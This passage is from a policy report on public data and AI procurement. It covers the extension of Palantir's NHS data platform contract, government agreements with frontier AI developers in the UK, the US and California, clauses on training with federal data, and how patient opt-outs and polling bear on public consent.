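The first three-year term ends in March 2027, a point the press calls the break clause. NHS England's chief data officer, Ayub Bhayat, told MPs that NHS England had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if it was not going to extend the contract. The government was already reviewing the contract in June, according to Constantin's *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir* (2026). Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the review found replacing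 Palantir within four months would be too disruptive.

The government expects a new competition to take 18 months, so the NHS would have had to start one in September 2025 to have a new supplier under contract by March 2027. If moving the hospitals to the new system then took another year, it would have had to start in September 2024, six months after Palantir's contract began. It would not have been sensible to start replacing a national system that soon. The NHS had a legal right to leave in 2027, but the first term was too short for it to prepare a replacement.

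*Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026), written for the campaign group Foxglove, called the review's reported conclusion "nonsense" because Palantir must keep the service running for up to 24 months after the contract ends. The NHS could therefore have given notice in 2026 and used that time to find and install a replacement.

Hegarty is right that ministers did not have to choose between an extension and switching the platform off. But 24 months from March 2027 is March 2029, when the extension also ends, so hospitals would have had Palantir's software for about as long under either plan. The NHS would have had more bargaining power if it had given notice, because Palantir would have been working under an exit plan with no prospect of a further term. The extension instead gives Palantir two ordinary years as the supplier and a chance to win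 more work. Giving notice would also have been risky, because the NHS would have used up its guaranteed support if the replacement had been late.

### The 2026 decision

Frith announced the decision on 16 November 2026. The contract will run until March 2029, and the tender for its successor will open in the second half of 2027. The successor will emphasise open standards, and the government wants more room for British technology, although foreign companies may bid. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". Palantir welcomed it and promised more investment in Britain.

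If the £330 million were spread evenly, the two extra years would bring in about £94 million. Hegarty (2026) reports in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that a Palantir lobbyist told MPs the company would use the time to position itself better for future contracts. Frith did not say whether Palantir would be allowed to compete for the new contract.

The announced dates leave very little time to move:

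| Tender opens | Tender ends, after 18 months | Time left before the contract ends on 31 March 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of July 2027 | End of December 2028 | 3 months |
| Start of October 2027 | End of March 2029 | None |
| End of December 2027 | End of June 2029 | 3 months too late |

Even in the best case, the new supplier would have three months to replace Palantir, less than the four months described in the review as impractical. Palantir is the only bidder that could certainly provide a full service on 1 April 2029, because it wouldn't have to move anything. If ministers let it bid and then gave extra marks for a quick and safe start, they would unintentionally favour it.

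The original roll-out gives a rough idea of how long a move might take. The platform reached 139 trusts about 27 months after the contract began, or about five trusts a month. At that pace, a new supplier starting in January 2029 would reach the last of them around the end of March 2031. The move could be faster, because the data model already exists and trusts that never used the platform have little to move, but it could also be slower, because a hospital that relies on a tool every day needs more care than one trying it for the first time.

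The number of trusts using the platform is also likely to grow. The Department of Health and Social Care confirmed in April 2026 that, under its planning framework, the NHS expects every trust and care board to join and start using the main products by 2028/29. That financial year ends on the day Palantir's contract is due to end. Unless ministers change the target, some hospitals will be learning Foundry while others prepare to leave it. The department told Parliament in January that the platform is not formally compulsory, but hospital managers may see little difference between an official expectation and a rule.

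Palantir could therefore stay past March 2029. The original contract lets the NHS extend it twice, by a year each time, to March 2031. Frith's announcement was a political commitment, and those options remain unless the parties amend the contract. If the tender runs late, an extension will be the easiest way to keep the service going. The clause on support after the end of the contract could also keep Palantir in place until 2031.

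If the NHS again has to give about three months' notice, ministers will have to decide on a further extension by around December 2028. Under the announced timetable, the tender will finish around then at the earliest, so they may not yet know who the new supplier is. They would be in the same position as in November 2026, with no replacement ready for a service that hospitals use every day.

To avoid this, ministers could open the tender early in 2027, which would leave about nine months for the move. They could also split the contract so that the hospitals' copies move in groups and NHS England's national copy moves last. Because each trust controls its own copy, some could switch to other tools without waiting for the national tender. Good Law Project wants the government to start helping them do that now. According to the group, the transition begins in January 2027, and if officials spend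 that year listing connections, moving code out of Foundry where they can and testing alternatives, three months at the end might be enough for some hospitals.

The campaigners' own evidence suggests that this is possible. If 29 trusts have never used the platform, they aren't locked in. Leaving would probably be hardest for the hospitals that use it heavily and for NHS England's national copy, so a plan for leaving should start with those.

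### Signs of lock-in to check before signing

A buyer can look for most of these before it signs anything, including a free trial.

- **Nobody knows the price after the trial.** The buyer should get prices for the following years in writing before the supplier connects its software to anything. The Cabinet Office did this with its border system, fixing the later charges in the same contract as the free evaluation.
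- **The promised competition has no date.** The trial contract should name the month in which the tender will open, and a senior official should have to explain publicly any further purchase without one.
- **The first chance to leave comes too soon to use.** The buyer should add the time needed for a tender to the time needed for a move, then count back from the break. If the answer falls within the first year of the contract, the break is of little use.
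- **The supplier promises exports but has never demonstrated a move.** The buyer can export one working tool with its data and ask another company to rebuild it. The time and cost of that test give a much better estimate of the cost of leaving than any clause.
- **The buyer will own tools that it can't run elsewhere.** For each important tool, the contract should state which parts depend on the supplier's software, and the buyer should use common programming languages for the rest.
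- **Only the supplier's engineers can fix the system.** The buyer should ask how many of its own staff could keep the service running for a month without them.
- **Support after the contract has no agreed price.** A right to 24 months of help is worth much less if the supplier can name its fee once the customer has no alternative.
- **The evaluation ends after the renewal decision.** Researchers need comparison hospitals from the beginning, so the buyer should choose at random which ones get the system first and require results several months before it has to give notice.

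## Reading agreements between governments and frontier AI developers

NHS England's contract explicitly bans Palantir from training AI models on patients' data. Agreements between governments and frontier developers are often much vaguer. A minister announces a partnership, the company promises to help with science or public services, and it is hard to tell whether any data will change hands. Six questions about the signed text clear up most of the confusion:

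1. Is the text binding? A memorandum of understanding usually isn't.
2. Which datasets does it name? A phrase like "data assets" gives the company access to nothing, though it may hint at what the two sides plan to discuss.
3. May the company train on the data? If the text doesn't mention training, another contract or the general law decides.
4. Can rivals get the same terms? Look for an exclusivity clause, then for signs that anyone invited a second company.
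5. When does it end? Without an end date, the public body has no natural moment to reconsider.
6. What has the government published? A press release can leave out the terms that matter most.

If the text leaves a question unanswered, the public body should get the answer in writing before it hands over any data.

### Five arrangements compared

The table applies the questions to three British memorandums, the US government's Genesis Mission (a programme to speed up research with AI) and California's purchase of Anthropic's Claude.

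| | UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Genesis Mission, from November 2025 | California and Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | No | No | No | The president's order binds federal agencies; companies sign their own agreements | Yes, as a purchasing contract |
| Datasets named | None | None | Fusion energy, as an example | Federal scientific datasets in general | None; Claude sees what staff give it |
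| Training on the data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Planned, on terms left to later agreements | Standard state terms ban it for non-public data without written permission |
| Same terms for rivals? | Nothing prevents it | Nothing prevents it | Nothing prevents it | 24 organisations joined in the first month | OpenAI got a similar deal in December 2026 |
| End date | None | None | After 36 months | None for the programme | Not in the announcements |
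| Published | Full text | Full text | Full text | The order and a list of partners | Announcements, standard terms, and contracts on a state website |

Nothing in the three memorandums, the Genesis order, or California's announcements and standard terms gives any company exclusive rights to train on government data. Of the five arrangements, only Genesis includes plans for large-scale training, and it involves many companies at once.

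### The British memorandums

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed all three memorandums. The first, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), is mostly about helping people find government information and services online. Its only reference to public data is in a line about scientific progress, which would build on "existing UK strengths in R&D and data assets". That phrase is broad enough to cover anything from weather records to hospital scans.

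The second, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), proposes "a new technical information sharing programme" with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The programme concerns the models' capabilities and risks, so the information would mostly flow from OpenAI to the government. The memorandum also mentions possible projects in justice, defence and education. Officials in those fields hold very sensitive records, which OpenAI could see only under a separate contract.

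DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is more specific. Google DeepMind will work with the government and scientists to set priorities for "AI-ready datasets in strategically important domains", such as fusion energy. The two sides may not process personal data between them "without an appropriate data sharing agreement in place". In return, British scientists get priority access to some of the company's research tools.

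The fusion clause gives Google DeepMind a say in which data the government cleans up first, but doesn't give it any data. Only a few machines have run large fusion experiments, so rivals can't easily replace their records. If the government prepares the measurements that suit Google DeepMind's methods and leaves other measurements in old formats, the company gains a head start even if everyone can download the result. The government can limit this advantage by asking several developers what they need and publishing the answers.

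An official reading the memorandum also needs to look for related documents. On the same day, the AI Security Institute announced its own research memorandum with the company. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* promises "shared access to data and ideas" for safety research, including studies of how AI affects the economy. For the economic studies, "data" could mean the company's usage figures, official statistics or both.

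Under DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind, taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competition for government work. The clause is sensible, but a company still learns from months of meetings with the department. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Anthropic describes this as building on its own memorandum with DSIT, and the two had worked together on AI in public services since signing it. The memorandum gave Anthropic no right to the work, and the company may have won it on merit, but it had longer than most competitors to find out what the department wanted.

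The assistant also raises serious data questions because people will tell it about their jobs, training and benefits. The contract governing those conversations therefore matters far more than the memorandum.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order told the Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, to build a platform that combines the government's supercomputers with its scientific data. The platform is to provide "secure access to appropriate datasets, including proprietary, federally curated, and open scientific datasets". The government wants to use these datasets to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses.

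In December the department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organisations. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but also young companies such as Periodic Labs and Radical AI.

The order tells the department to write standard agreements for sharing data and models, and to set policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets. Outsiders must also pass security vetting before they can use the platform. The order doesn't settle who may keep a model trained on the data, so a citizen who wants to know what OpenAI may do with a laboratory's measurements has to find the agreement for that project.

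The order lets the department use *cooperative research and development agreements*, under which a company and a federal laboratory work on a project together. The law gives the company the option of an exclusive licence, in an agreed field, to inventions that laboratory staff make during the project. It also lets the parties keep some results confidential for up to five years. One company might therefore control the most useful product of the raw data, even if every approved company can still use the data.

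There is a good case for this, because a company may not put its own engineers and money into a project if competitors can copy the result immediately. But officials should ask, as with any other head start, what the company is spending and how long it needs to recover it. The US law against exclusive distribution doesn't help here, because it covers only information that agencies make public.

### California and Claude

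California's arrangement with Anthropic is an ordinary purchase with unusual extras. *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026) lists the extras as half-price seats for state agencies, cities and counties; free staff training; and advice from Anthropic's developers on how agencies organise their work.

The government does not hand over any dataset in bulk, but staff have to give Claude information to work on, and some of them handle sensitive material. The motor vehicles department uses Claude to shorten waiting times, and the agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, uses it for internal workflows.

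The most important clause is in the state's standard terms. Under the California Department of General Services' *Generative AI ITGP*, a supplier "shall not incorporate any Non-Public State Data into GenAI Training Data" or use such data to tune, maintain, improve or develop its AI. The only exception is if the state gives written permission that specifies the data and the permitted use. The California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025) classes the questions that officials type, and the answers they get, as state data.

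Together these clauses are stronger than a ban on training alone, because they also cover improvement and the conversations themselves. The ban doesn't cover public data, which makes sense because any rival can get them too.

In July 2025, the California Department of Technology told agencies that direct contracts with AI suppliers must include the state's cloud and AI terms (*Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools*, 2025). The Anthropic contract presumably includes them. Readers can check on the state's procurement website, where the state posts this programme's contracts, according to the department's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*.

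Anthropic's Claude was the first general AI tool on the state's new purchasing portal, but the department's July 2025 notice had already told agencies how to buy rival tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini. In December 2025 the state invited any qualified company to offer AI tools at pre-negotiated discounts, according to BidPulsar's *Statewide IT Shared Services for Enterprise GenAI Tools, Services and Productivity Solutions* (2025), a copy of the official notice. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI announced its own agreement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*, reports that agencies pay no monthly fee per user and half price for what they use. The state's attorney general had sued OpenAI only weeks earlier, so the negotiations evidently didn't protect the company from legal action by the state.

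### Grok and federal data

The six questions can be used only when there is a text to read. In 2025 Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House team set up to cut federal spending, while owning xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. On 23 May 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that DOGE staff were using a customised version of Grok to analyse government data and prepare reports. Two of them said DOGE staff had also told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use it, although the department had not approved it.

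A homeland security spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed employees towards any particular product. Musk, xAI and the White House did not respond to Reuters. The reporters could not determine which data DOGE had put into Grok or how the customised system worked. The system may have sent nothing back to xAI, or xAI may have been able to keep everything.

The critics worried that xAI might be able to train on records that no other developer could see, and that Musk's companies, which bid for federal contracts, might learn confidential details about their competitors. Federal criminal law bars officials from taking part in government decisions that affect their own finances. Richard Painter, formerly President George W. Bush's ethics lawyer, thought Musk could have broken this law if he had personally taken part in the decision to use Grok, but Reuters did not report that he took part.

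After Musk left the government at the end of May 2025, xAI became one of its suppliers through formal agreements. In July the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, with matching contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In September xAI offered federal agencies 18 months of Grok for 42 cents each, including help from its engineers in adopting it. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would bring Grok onto its networks.

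These contracts clarify some aspects of later use, but not what happened to the data in early 2025, and no published evidence seems to establish that xAI trained on that data. Other developers now have comparable contracts, so xAI's position is far from exclusive. The episode is still the worst of the cases here from an official's point of view, because there were apparently no published terms to check or enforce.

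### How a company gains without training rights

A company can get ahead of its rivals without training on government records, most visibly by charging very little. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, began to sign cheap introductory deals with AI companies. GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. OpenAI offered ChatGPT to each executive agency for the same price. Palantir similarly started at the NHS for £1.

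The low prices lasted about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI agreed to a new deal that runs through 2028 and charges agencies for what they use (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). GSA extended Anthropic's $1 offer by a month (Robles, 2026, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*), then replaced it with a 40% discount that has no minimum spend and also covers state, local and tribal governments.

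Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) estimates that the discounts will save the government $1 billion. If those savings are measured against list prices, agencies would pay about $1.5 billion for usage that would otherwise cost $2.5 billion. Federal civilian agencies were using Claude about 20 times as much as a year earlier. The introductory price had increased use as intended, although use was also growing quickly outside government.

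A newcomer may not be able to match such offers. Suppose an established company charges $20 a month for a seat that costs it $8 to run. At half price it still makes $2 a seat, but a smaller company that pays $11 a seat for computing would lose $1. A free trial is even harder to match, because the smaller company has to pay for it with investors' money.

Security approval is another barrier. Cloud software generally needs federal authorisation before agencies can put their data in it, and software for classified work needs further approval. The checks protect the public, but they cost money and can take many months. A company that has passed them can sell to the next agency more quickly, while a start-up has to pay for approval before it has any government income.

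Companies also place staff inside agencies or close to them. Anthropic's developers advise Californian departments, Google DeepMind may lend engineers to British ones, and OpenAI's engineers will work with agencies in Singapore. These staff learn how the agency works, as DeepMind did at the Royal Free, and may also find out what it will ask for in its next tender.

Official use also produces feedback. Constantin reports that linguists in Minnesota use ChatGPT to draft translations and then correct them, so work that took weeks now takes under 48 hours. A draft paired with an expert's correction is close to an ideal training example. Under California's standard terms, a supplier could not use non-public corrections to improve its model without permission. But it might still learn from customer complaints, usage counts or its engineers' notes that the model handles one language badly, and use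 data from elsewhere to fix the problem.

These advantages are mostly the normal result of having a large customer, and some of them benefit the public through better products. Public bodies can reduce them without turning away discounted offers. Before starting, they can ask what the price will be once the discount ends. They can also write down what visiting engineers learn about their systems and give every bidder in the next competition the same briefing.

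### The proposed federal contract clause

Until recently, protection for federal data depended heavily on each supplier's terms. OpenAI pledged in 2025 not to train on what agencies enter into ChatGPT or on the answers it gives them, according to Particle's *GSA Adds OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to Federal AI List*. The pledge is useful, but OpenAI wrote it and might later change it.

GSA wants to replace such promises with a standard clause. Its first draft, from March 2026, treated both officials' inputs and the model's outputs as government data and barred suppliers from using either to train or improve their commercial models. After complaints from industry, GSA held a listening session, revised the text and published it as a proposed rule in June.

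The revision drew more than 75 comments by the August deadline. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the main dispute is over who has to comply. Many suppliers sell a platform that runs somebody else's model. Palantir objected that it would be responsible for models it doesn't control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia was concerned about *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It worried that the publishers of these models might have to accept duties over government data they never receive. Since they can't do that, agencies could lose the right to use their models.

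Nvidia is right about the data, though it has an interest in the matter because it sells chips to users of open models. If an agency runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the publisher receives none of the agency's data, so a ban on training protects nothing. GSA could fix this by placing the data duties on whichever company receives the data. Palantir's argument is weaker here, because a platform provider can control where it sends a customer's records even if it can't control how a model answers.

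The dispute matters for monopoly because small companies can build on open models, as Estonia's researchers do, instead of paying to train their own. More than 230 companies, including Google and OpenAI, signed a letter in July defending open models, partly because they help customers avoid lock-in. A clause that unintentionally excluded open models would leave agencies with a few closed suppliers, all well protected against misuse of the data.

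### Competition or a club

On an optimistic reading, governments have created real competition. Washington Technology's *GSA adds global AI providers to the schedule* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini became available on the same federal purchasing list. Britain signed with three rivals in ten months, and Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* noted that the OpenAI memorandum would not stop Britain from taking an offer from Anthropic. In November 2026, the California Department of Technology's *CDT Procurement Exchange* listed six suppliers of general AI tools. The state's own assistant, Poppy, lets staff compare several companies' models side by side, according to the department's *Meet Poppy*. With no minimum spend, an agency that dislikes one model can use another.

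On the other reading, these companies compete hard with each other, but newcomers can't join them. Much the same companies have agreements in Washington, Sacramento, London and Singapore. They can afford the discounts, security checks and visiting engineers. Engadget also suggested that regulators who depend on a company's tools may become more inclined to favour that company.

Both readings fit the evidence because they apply to different groups, established developers and newcomers. OpenAI's arrival in California suggests that one established developer can match another's terms within months, so none is likely to entrench itself against the others through these deals alone. The evidence on newcomers is thinner. The 24 Genesis partners include start-ups, and California invited applications from any qualified company, but this doesn't show that small firms win much business. Officials could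 settle the question by publishing each year how much they spent with suppliers outside the largest few and how long a new supplier took to get approval.

The main barriers are money, approval and experience. Sharing more data with start-ups would do little to lower them. Paying for a small supplier's security checks, or letting it rely on its cloud provider's checks, would probably help more.

### When the government shuts a developer out

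Even an established supplier can quickly lose its government business. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the US military from using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred it from certain military contracts and subcontracts, Newsday reported. President Trump also ordered every federal agency to remove its technology. GSA and the State Department were among the agencies that immediately began complying, according to PubKGroup.

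The damage could spread well beyond direct sales. Lawyers writing in National Law Review advised federal contractors to list everywhere they used Anthropic's products, including in their commercial work, and to plan for doing without them.

A judge temporarily blocked the designation, and the administration appealed, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The White House later began to repair relations. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives enormous power to whichever agency negotiates the contract. By late October Anthropic had its new discount agreement with GSA.

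The episode complicates the fear that governments and favoured companies will protect each other, since a state that can exclude a developer is hardly under its control. But exclusion can also reduce competition, because every supplier the government removes leaves more work for the others. It also puts pressure on the remaining suppliers to accept whatever terms officials want. The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) points out that California signed its agreement with Anthropic while the federal dispute continued. Having several governments as customers gave the company some protection.

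The government's power to exclude suppliers needs limits for the same reason as its power to favour them. The government should have to give reasons for excluding a company, and the company should be able to challenge them in court before its customers leave. Agencies can protect themselves as Singapore's GovTech does, by keeping their data and tools separate from the model.

### The National Data Library

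Britain's planned National Data Library could make many separate data deals unnecessary. The Labour Party promised the library in its 2024 election manifesto, to bring together research programmes and help public services use data. In January 2025 the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government had commissioned, recommended quickly identifying at least five valuable public datasets to open to researchers and companies. Ministers accepted the recommendation and later set aside more than £100 million for the library.

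As of January 2026 the library was still a set of early projects, and developers couldn't yet apply to it for data. One project involved the Met Office, the national weather service, whose records could help councils judge how much grit to buy for icy roads. Another involved legal records at the National Archives, which could support AI tools that give small businesses legal help.

Those plans set no single licence for training AI. The terms therefore depended on the type of data and the body that held them:

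- Anyone can generally re-use data published under the Open Government Licence, including commercially, if they credit the source.
- For de-identified administrative records, the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public bodies give accredited researchers access for research in the public interest. That power excludes health records.
- Patient data have their own project, the Health Data Research Service, for which the government and the Wellcome Trust promised up to £600 million in 2025.

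The first route favours no company. The other two work through controlled access, and their terms need to specify whether a company may take away a model it has trained on the data. If every approved company may, they all start on equal terms. If none may, the data stay useful for research but do little for commercial AI. Leaving the decision to private negotiation would be worst for competition, because a frontier developer with a memorandum and an engineer in the department would have the best chance of getting permission.

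The library could also change how the fusion clause works in practice. Google DeepMind will help identify which datasets the government should prepare. If the government then releases them through the library to everyone on the same published terms and on the same date, the company will have influenced the choice of data but won't get the data before its rivals.

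## Keeping public consent

The National Data Library, or any other plan to share public records fairly, depends on people leaving their records in it. In England, patients can withhold theirs from research and planning through the national data opt-out, and about 3.5 million have. Opting out doesn't change their treatment, but researchers lose their records, and the remaining ones describe the population less accurately. Whoever runs the next project also has to start by explaining the previous one.

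Losing public consent, like tightening a privacy rule, can help the company that got the data first, because that company keeps any model it trained before the outcry. A later competitor is barely worse off if 5% of the records are missing, but it gets no data if the public body cancels the project.

### How a 5% opt-out can distort an estimate

Researchers lose little statistical power if 5% of patients opt out at random. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, imagined a study that looks for a small rise in a rare cancer among 10 million adults. With everyone's records, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That chance would fall to 78% if 5% of records were missing at random, and to 71% if 20% were.

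Opt-outs become a problem when one group opts out more than the rest. Suppose a health authority wants to predict emergency admissions among 100,000 residents, of whom 10,000 have a serious mental illness. In a year, 20% of that group and 5% of everyone else need an emergency admission, 6,500 people in all. Now suppose 5,000 residents opt out.

| | Nobody opts out | Opt-outs spread evenly | All have a mental illness | All have a mental illness, and they are the sicker half |
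|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a mental illness in the data | 10,000 | 9,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Their admissions | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Other people in the data | 90,000 | 85,500 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Their admissions | 4,500 | 4,275 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Estimated admission rate | 6.5% | 6.5% | 5.8% | 5.3% |

If everyone who opts out has a mental illness, the authority will expect about 5,800 admissions and get 6,500. If it knows from another source that 10,000 residents have such an illness, it can correct for this by counting each of their remaining records twice. But if the sicker half opted out, the correction only raises the estimated admission rate to 5.5%, and the authority cannot detect the error from the remaining data.

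Actual opt-out rates vary by place and age. At the end of June 2021, the rate was 2.3% in Doncaster and 11.4% in Oldham. It was 6.4% among people in their thirties and 2.8% among those aged 90 or over. Tazare and colleagues found no clear link with deprivation. They couldn't check whether people with particular illnesses opt out more, because researchers can't see the records of people who have opted out.

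The campaign group medConfidential argues in *Opt out rates over time* (2026) that opt-outs have had no material effect on research. Its best example is England's cancer registry, whose managers wrongly warned that the opt-out would destroy their dataset. This is a fair challenge to researchers who predict that opt-outs will ruin their data, though opt-outs could also cause bias that goes unpublished because nobody can measure it.

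### England's three failures

In 2013 NHS England announced care.data, a plan to collect coded records from GP practices for planning and research. It relied on a leaflet that was supposed to reach 99% of households, but a BBC poll found that fewer than a third had received it, according to *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*.

GPs at first supported care.data in principle, but turned against it when they found they were expected to inform patients without extra money or time, as *Media content analysis of general practitioners’ reactions to care.data* describes. Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, concluded that care.data lacked a *social licence*, meaning society expected more of it than compliance with the law. The government closed the scheme in 2016.

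In 2018, the health service wrote to patients who had already opted out, which according to medConfidential amounted to an invitation to opt back in. Most stayed out, and the total number of opt-outs kept rising each month into early 2019.

| Date | National opt-outs | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, when care.data closed | 1.23 million | 2.2% |
| July 2018 | 1.60 million | |
| End of May 2021 | 1.68 million | 2.8% |
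| End of June 2021 | 3.02 million | 5.0% |
| March 2025 | 3.46 million | 5.6% |
| June 2026 | | 5.7% |

The jump in 2021 came from a second attempt to build a central database of GP records. The government launched it on 12 May and gave people until 23 June to opt out. The number of opt-outs had risen by about 80,000 in the previous three years, but 1.34 million people opted out in June alone. Ministers postponed the collection until September and then indefinitely.

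In 2020, between these two attempts, NHS England collected GP records with little protest. It promised to use them only for pandemic planning and research, and the number of national opt-outs fell slightly. People may have been more forgiving in an emergency, but the promise was also easy to understand.

Researchers at two London universities then trained Foresight, an AI model, on those GP records and other NHS data. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* explains that the model predicts a patient's next medical event much as a chatbot predicts the next word. It learned from de-identified data on 57 million people.

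Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reported that in 2025 the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said nobody had told it that records collected for COVID-19 research were training an AI model. The committee wanted NHS England to stop the processing and refer itself to the Information Commissioner (RCGP, 2025). NHS England paused the project, and a July 2026 copy of its *Foresight AI case study* still described the project as paused.

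Foresight was England's closest equivalent to Epic's Comet models. Epic can keep training on the records its customers contribute while Foresight is stalled. A public body that mishandles consent can therefore widen a private company's lead without giving that company anything.

### What people object to about Palantir

The campaign against Palantir has more support in Parliament than those earlier protests had, but far fewer people have opted out. By October 2026, 112 MPs and six councils had backed calls to end the contract, according to DAUK's *Public and politicians urged to back NHS Palantir campaign* (2026). In August the health minister, James Frith, told a committee of MPs that about 60,000 people had opted out in four months, after a smaller rise of 20,000 when the NHS announced the platform in 2023. Frith was concerned that mistrust of Palantir would make people less willing to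 share data.

The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* puts 60,000 opt-outs at about 0.1% of England's population. In June 2021 alone, 22 times as many people opted out. Frith's letter put the opt-out rate before the 2021 plan below 1%, but it was 2.8%.

These opt-outs don't affect Palantir's platform. The Department of Health and Social Care told Parliament in July 2025 that the platform uses confidential patient information only locally and for direct care, so the national opt-out doesn't apply. Someone who opted out to keep their records from Palantir has instead withheld them from medical researchers. *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that another 44,000 people had taken the more direct route of filing formal objections under data protection law.

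Campaigners tend to list their objections together. The 38 Degrees petition *Stop Palantir taking over our public services!* describes Palantir as a secretive, profit-hungry American company that has a Trump donor as a co-founder and supplies US immigration enforcement and the Israeli military. Polls can help separate these objections.

YouGov (2023) asked about different operators of the platform in a poll for Foxglove, which campaigns against the contract. The research group Understanding Patient Data commissioned Kantar to track opinion and published the results in *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* and, in more detail, in *A State of the Nation* (2026). *A State of the Nation* also cites a YouGov poll for Eko, another campaign group.

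| Commissioned by | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxglove | 1,756 adults in England, 20–21 May 2023; this question went to the 1,537 who had not opted out or weren't sure | How likely would you be to opt out "if private companies were running and given access to" the platform? | 48% likely |
| Foxglove | As above | The same, if the NHS ran it "in-house" | 26% likely |
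| Foxglove | As above | The same, if "government officials were given access" | 41% likely |
| Understanding Patient Data | 1,279 UK adults, 14–18 May 2026 | Do you support the NHS working with these organisations on patient data? | Universities 46%, technology companies 35% |
| Understanding Patient Data | As above | Do you support NHS partnerships with Palantir? | 35% |
| Understanding Patient Data | As above | Which of these concerns do you have? | Access by the wrong people 44%, security 40%, company involvement 30% |
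| Eko | 2,097 UK adults, July 2026 | Is it acceptable for US technology firms to handle patients' medical data for the NHS? | 76% unacceptable |

The questions in the last four rows are paraphrases, so small differences in wording could matter.

Private involvement raised the share of people who expected to opt out by 22 percentage points. Access for government officials raised it by 15, so profit can't be the only objection. Many people seem to dislike anyone outside the health service seeing their records.

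Palantir's name seems to matter less than the campaign suggests. Support for working with Palantir was the same as for technology companies in general, although the two figures come from separate questions. Eko's 76% figure on foreign control is striking but hard to interpret, because the published result has no matching figure for British firms. Donnelly's *UK Public Opposed to Exploitation of NHS Data by International Tech Companies* reported an older YouGov poll, paid for by a health technology company, in which 70% opposed international technology companies using patients' data even if it was anonymised.

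Privacy is the most common worry, but more people said they were likelier to opt out because of the row over Palantir than because of an actual breach. In April 2026, news broke that someone had offered UK Biobank participants' data for sale in China. Among people who remembered stories about UK Biobank, 29% said the coverage made them more likely to opt out and 32% said it didn't. Among those who remembered stories about Palantir, 41% said it did and 29% said it didn't. Only about a third of the sample remembered each story, so each pair of figures comes from roughly 400 people.

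None of these questions was about exclusivity. MPs worry about dependence on one supplier, but patients may prefer fewer companies to have access, because their main fear is that the wrong people will see their records. An official who invites five developers to prevent a monopoly should therefore expect to explain more to the public.

The polls are also poor forecasts of how many people will opt out. Almost half of those asked in 2023 said they would probably opt out if private companies ran the platform, but about one person in 3,000 did so when the NHS chose Palantir that November.

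### Palantir's reply

Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain, told MPs in July 2025 that the doctors' union had put ideology ahead of patients' interests. This is partly true. Most of 38 Degrees' complaints are about Palantir's owners and other customers, and would apply even if the company had never mishandled an NHS record. Hegarty similarly cites the company's support for US immigration agents and the Israeli military.

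But opposition to private operators isn't confined to one party. In Foxglove's poll, 47% of 2019 Conservative voters expected to opt out if private companies ran the platform, compared with 54% of Labour voters. Nation.Cymru's *MPs warn Palantir’s role in public services is ‘unacceptable point of weakness’* reported that the science committee called its own objection "not ideologically motivated" and based it on dependence on foreign suppliers, an argument that would also apply to Microsoft.

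Even a purely political objection has practical effects if people act on it. A health service that needs everyone's records has to consider why people withhold them, including reasons it thinks are unfair.

### Whether the dispute kept hospitals away

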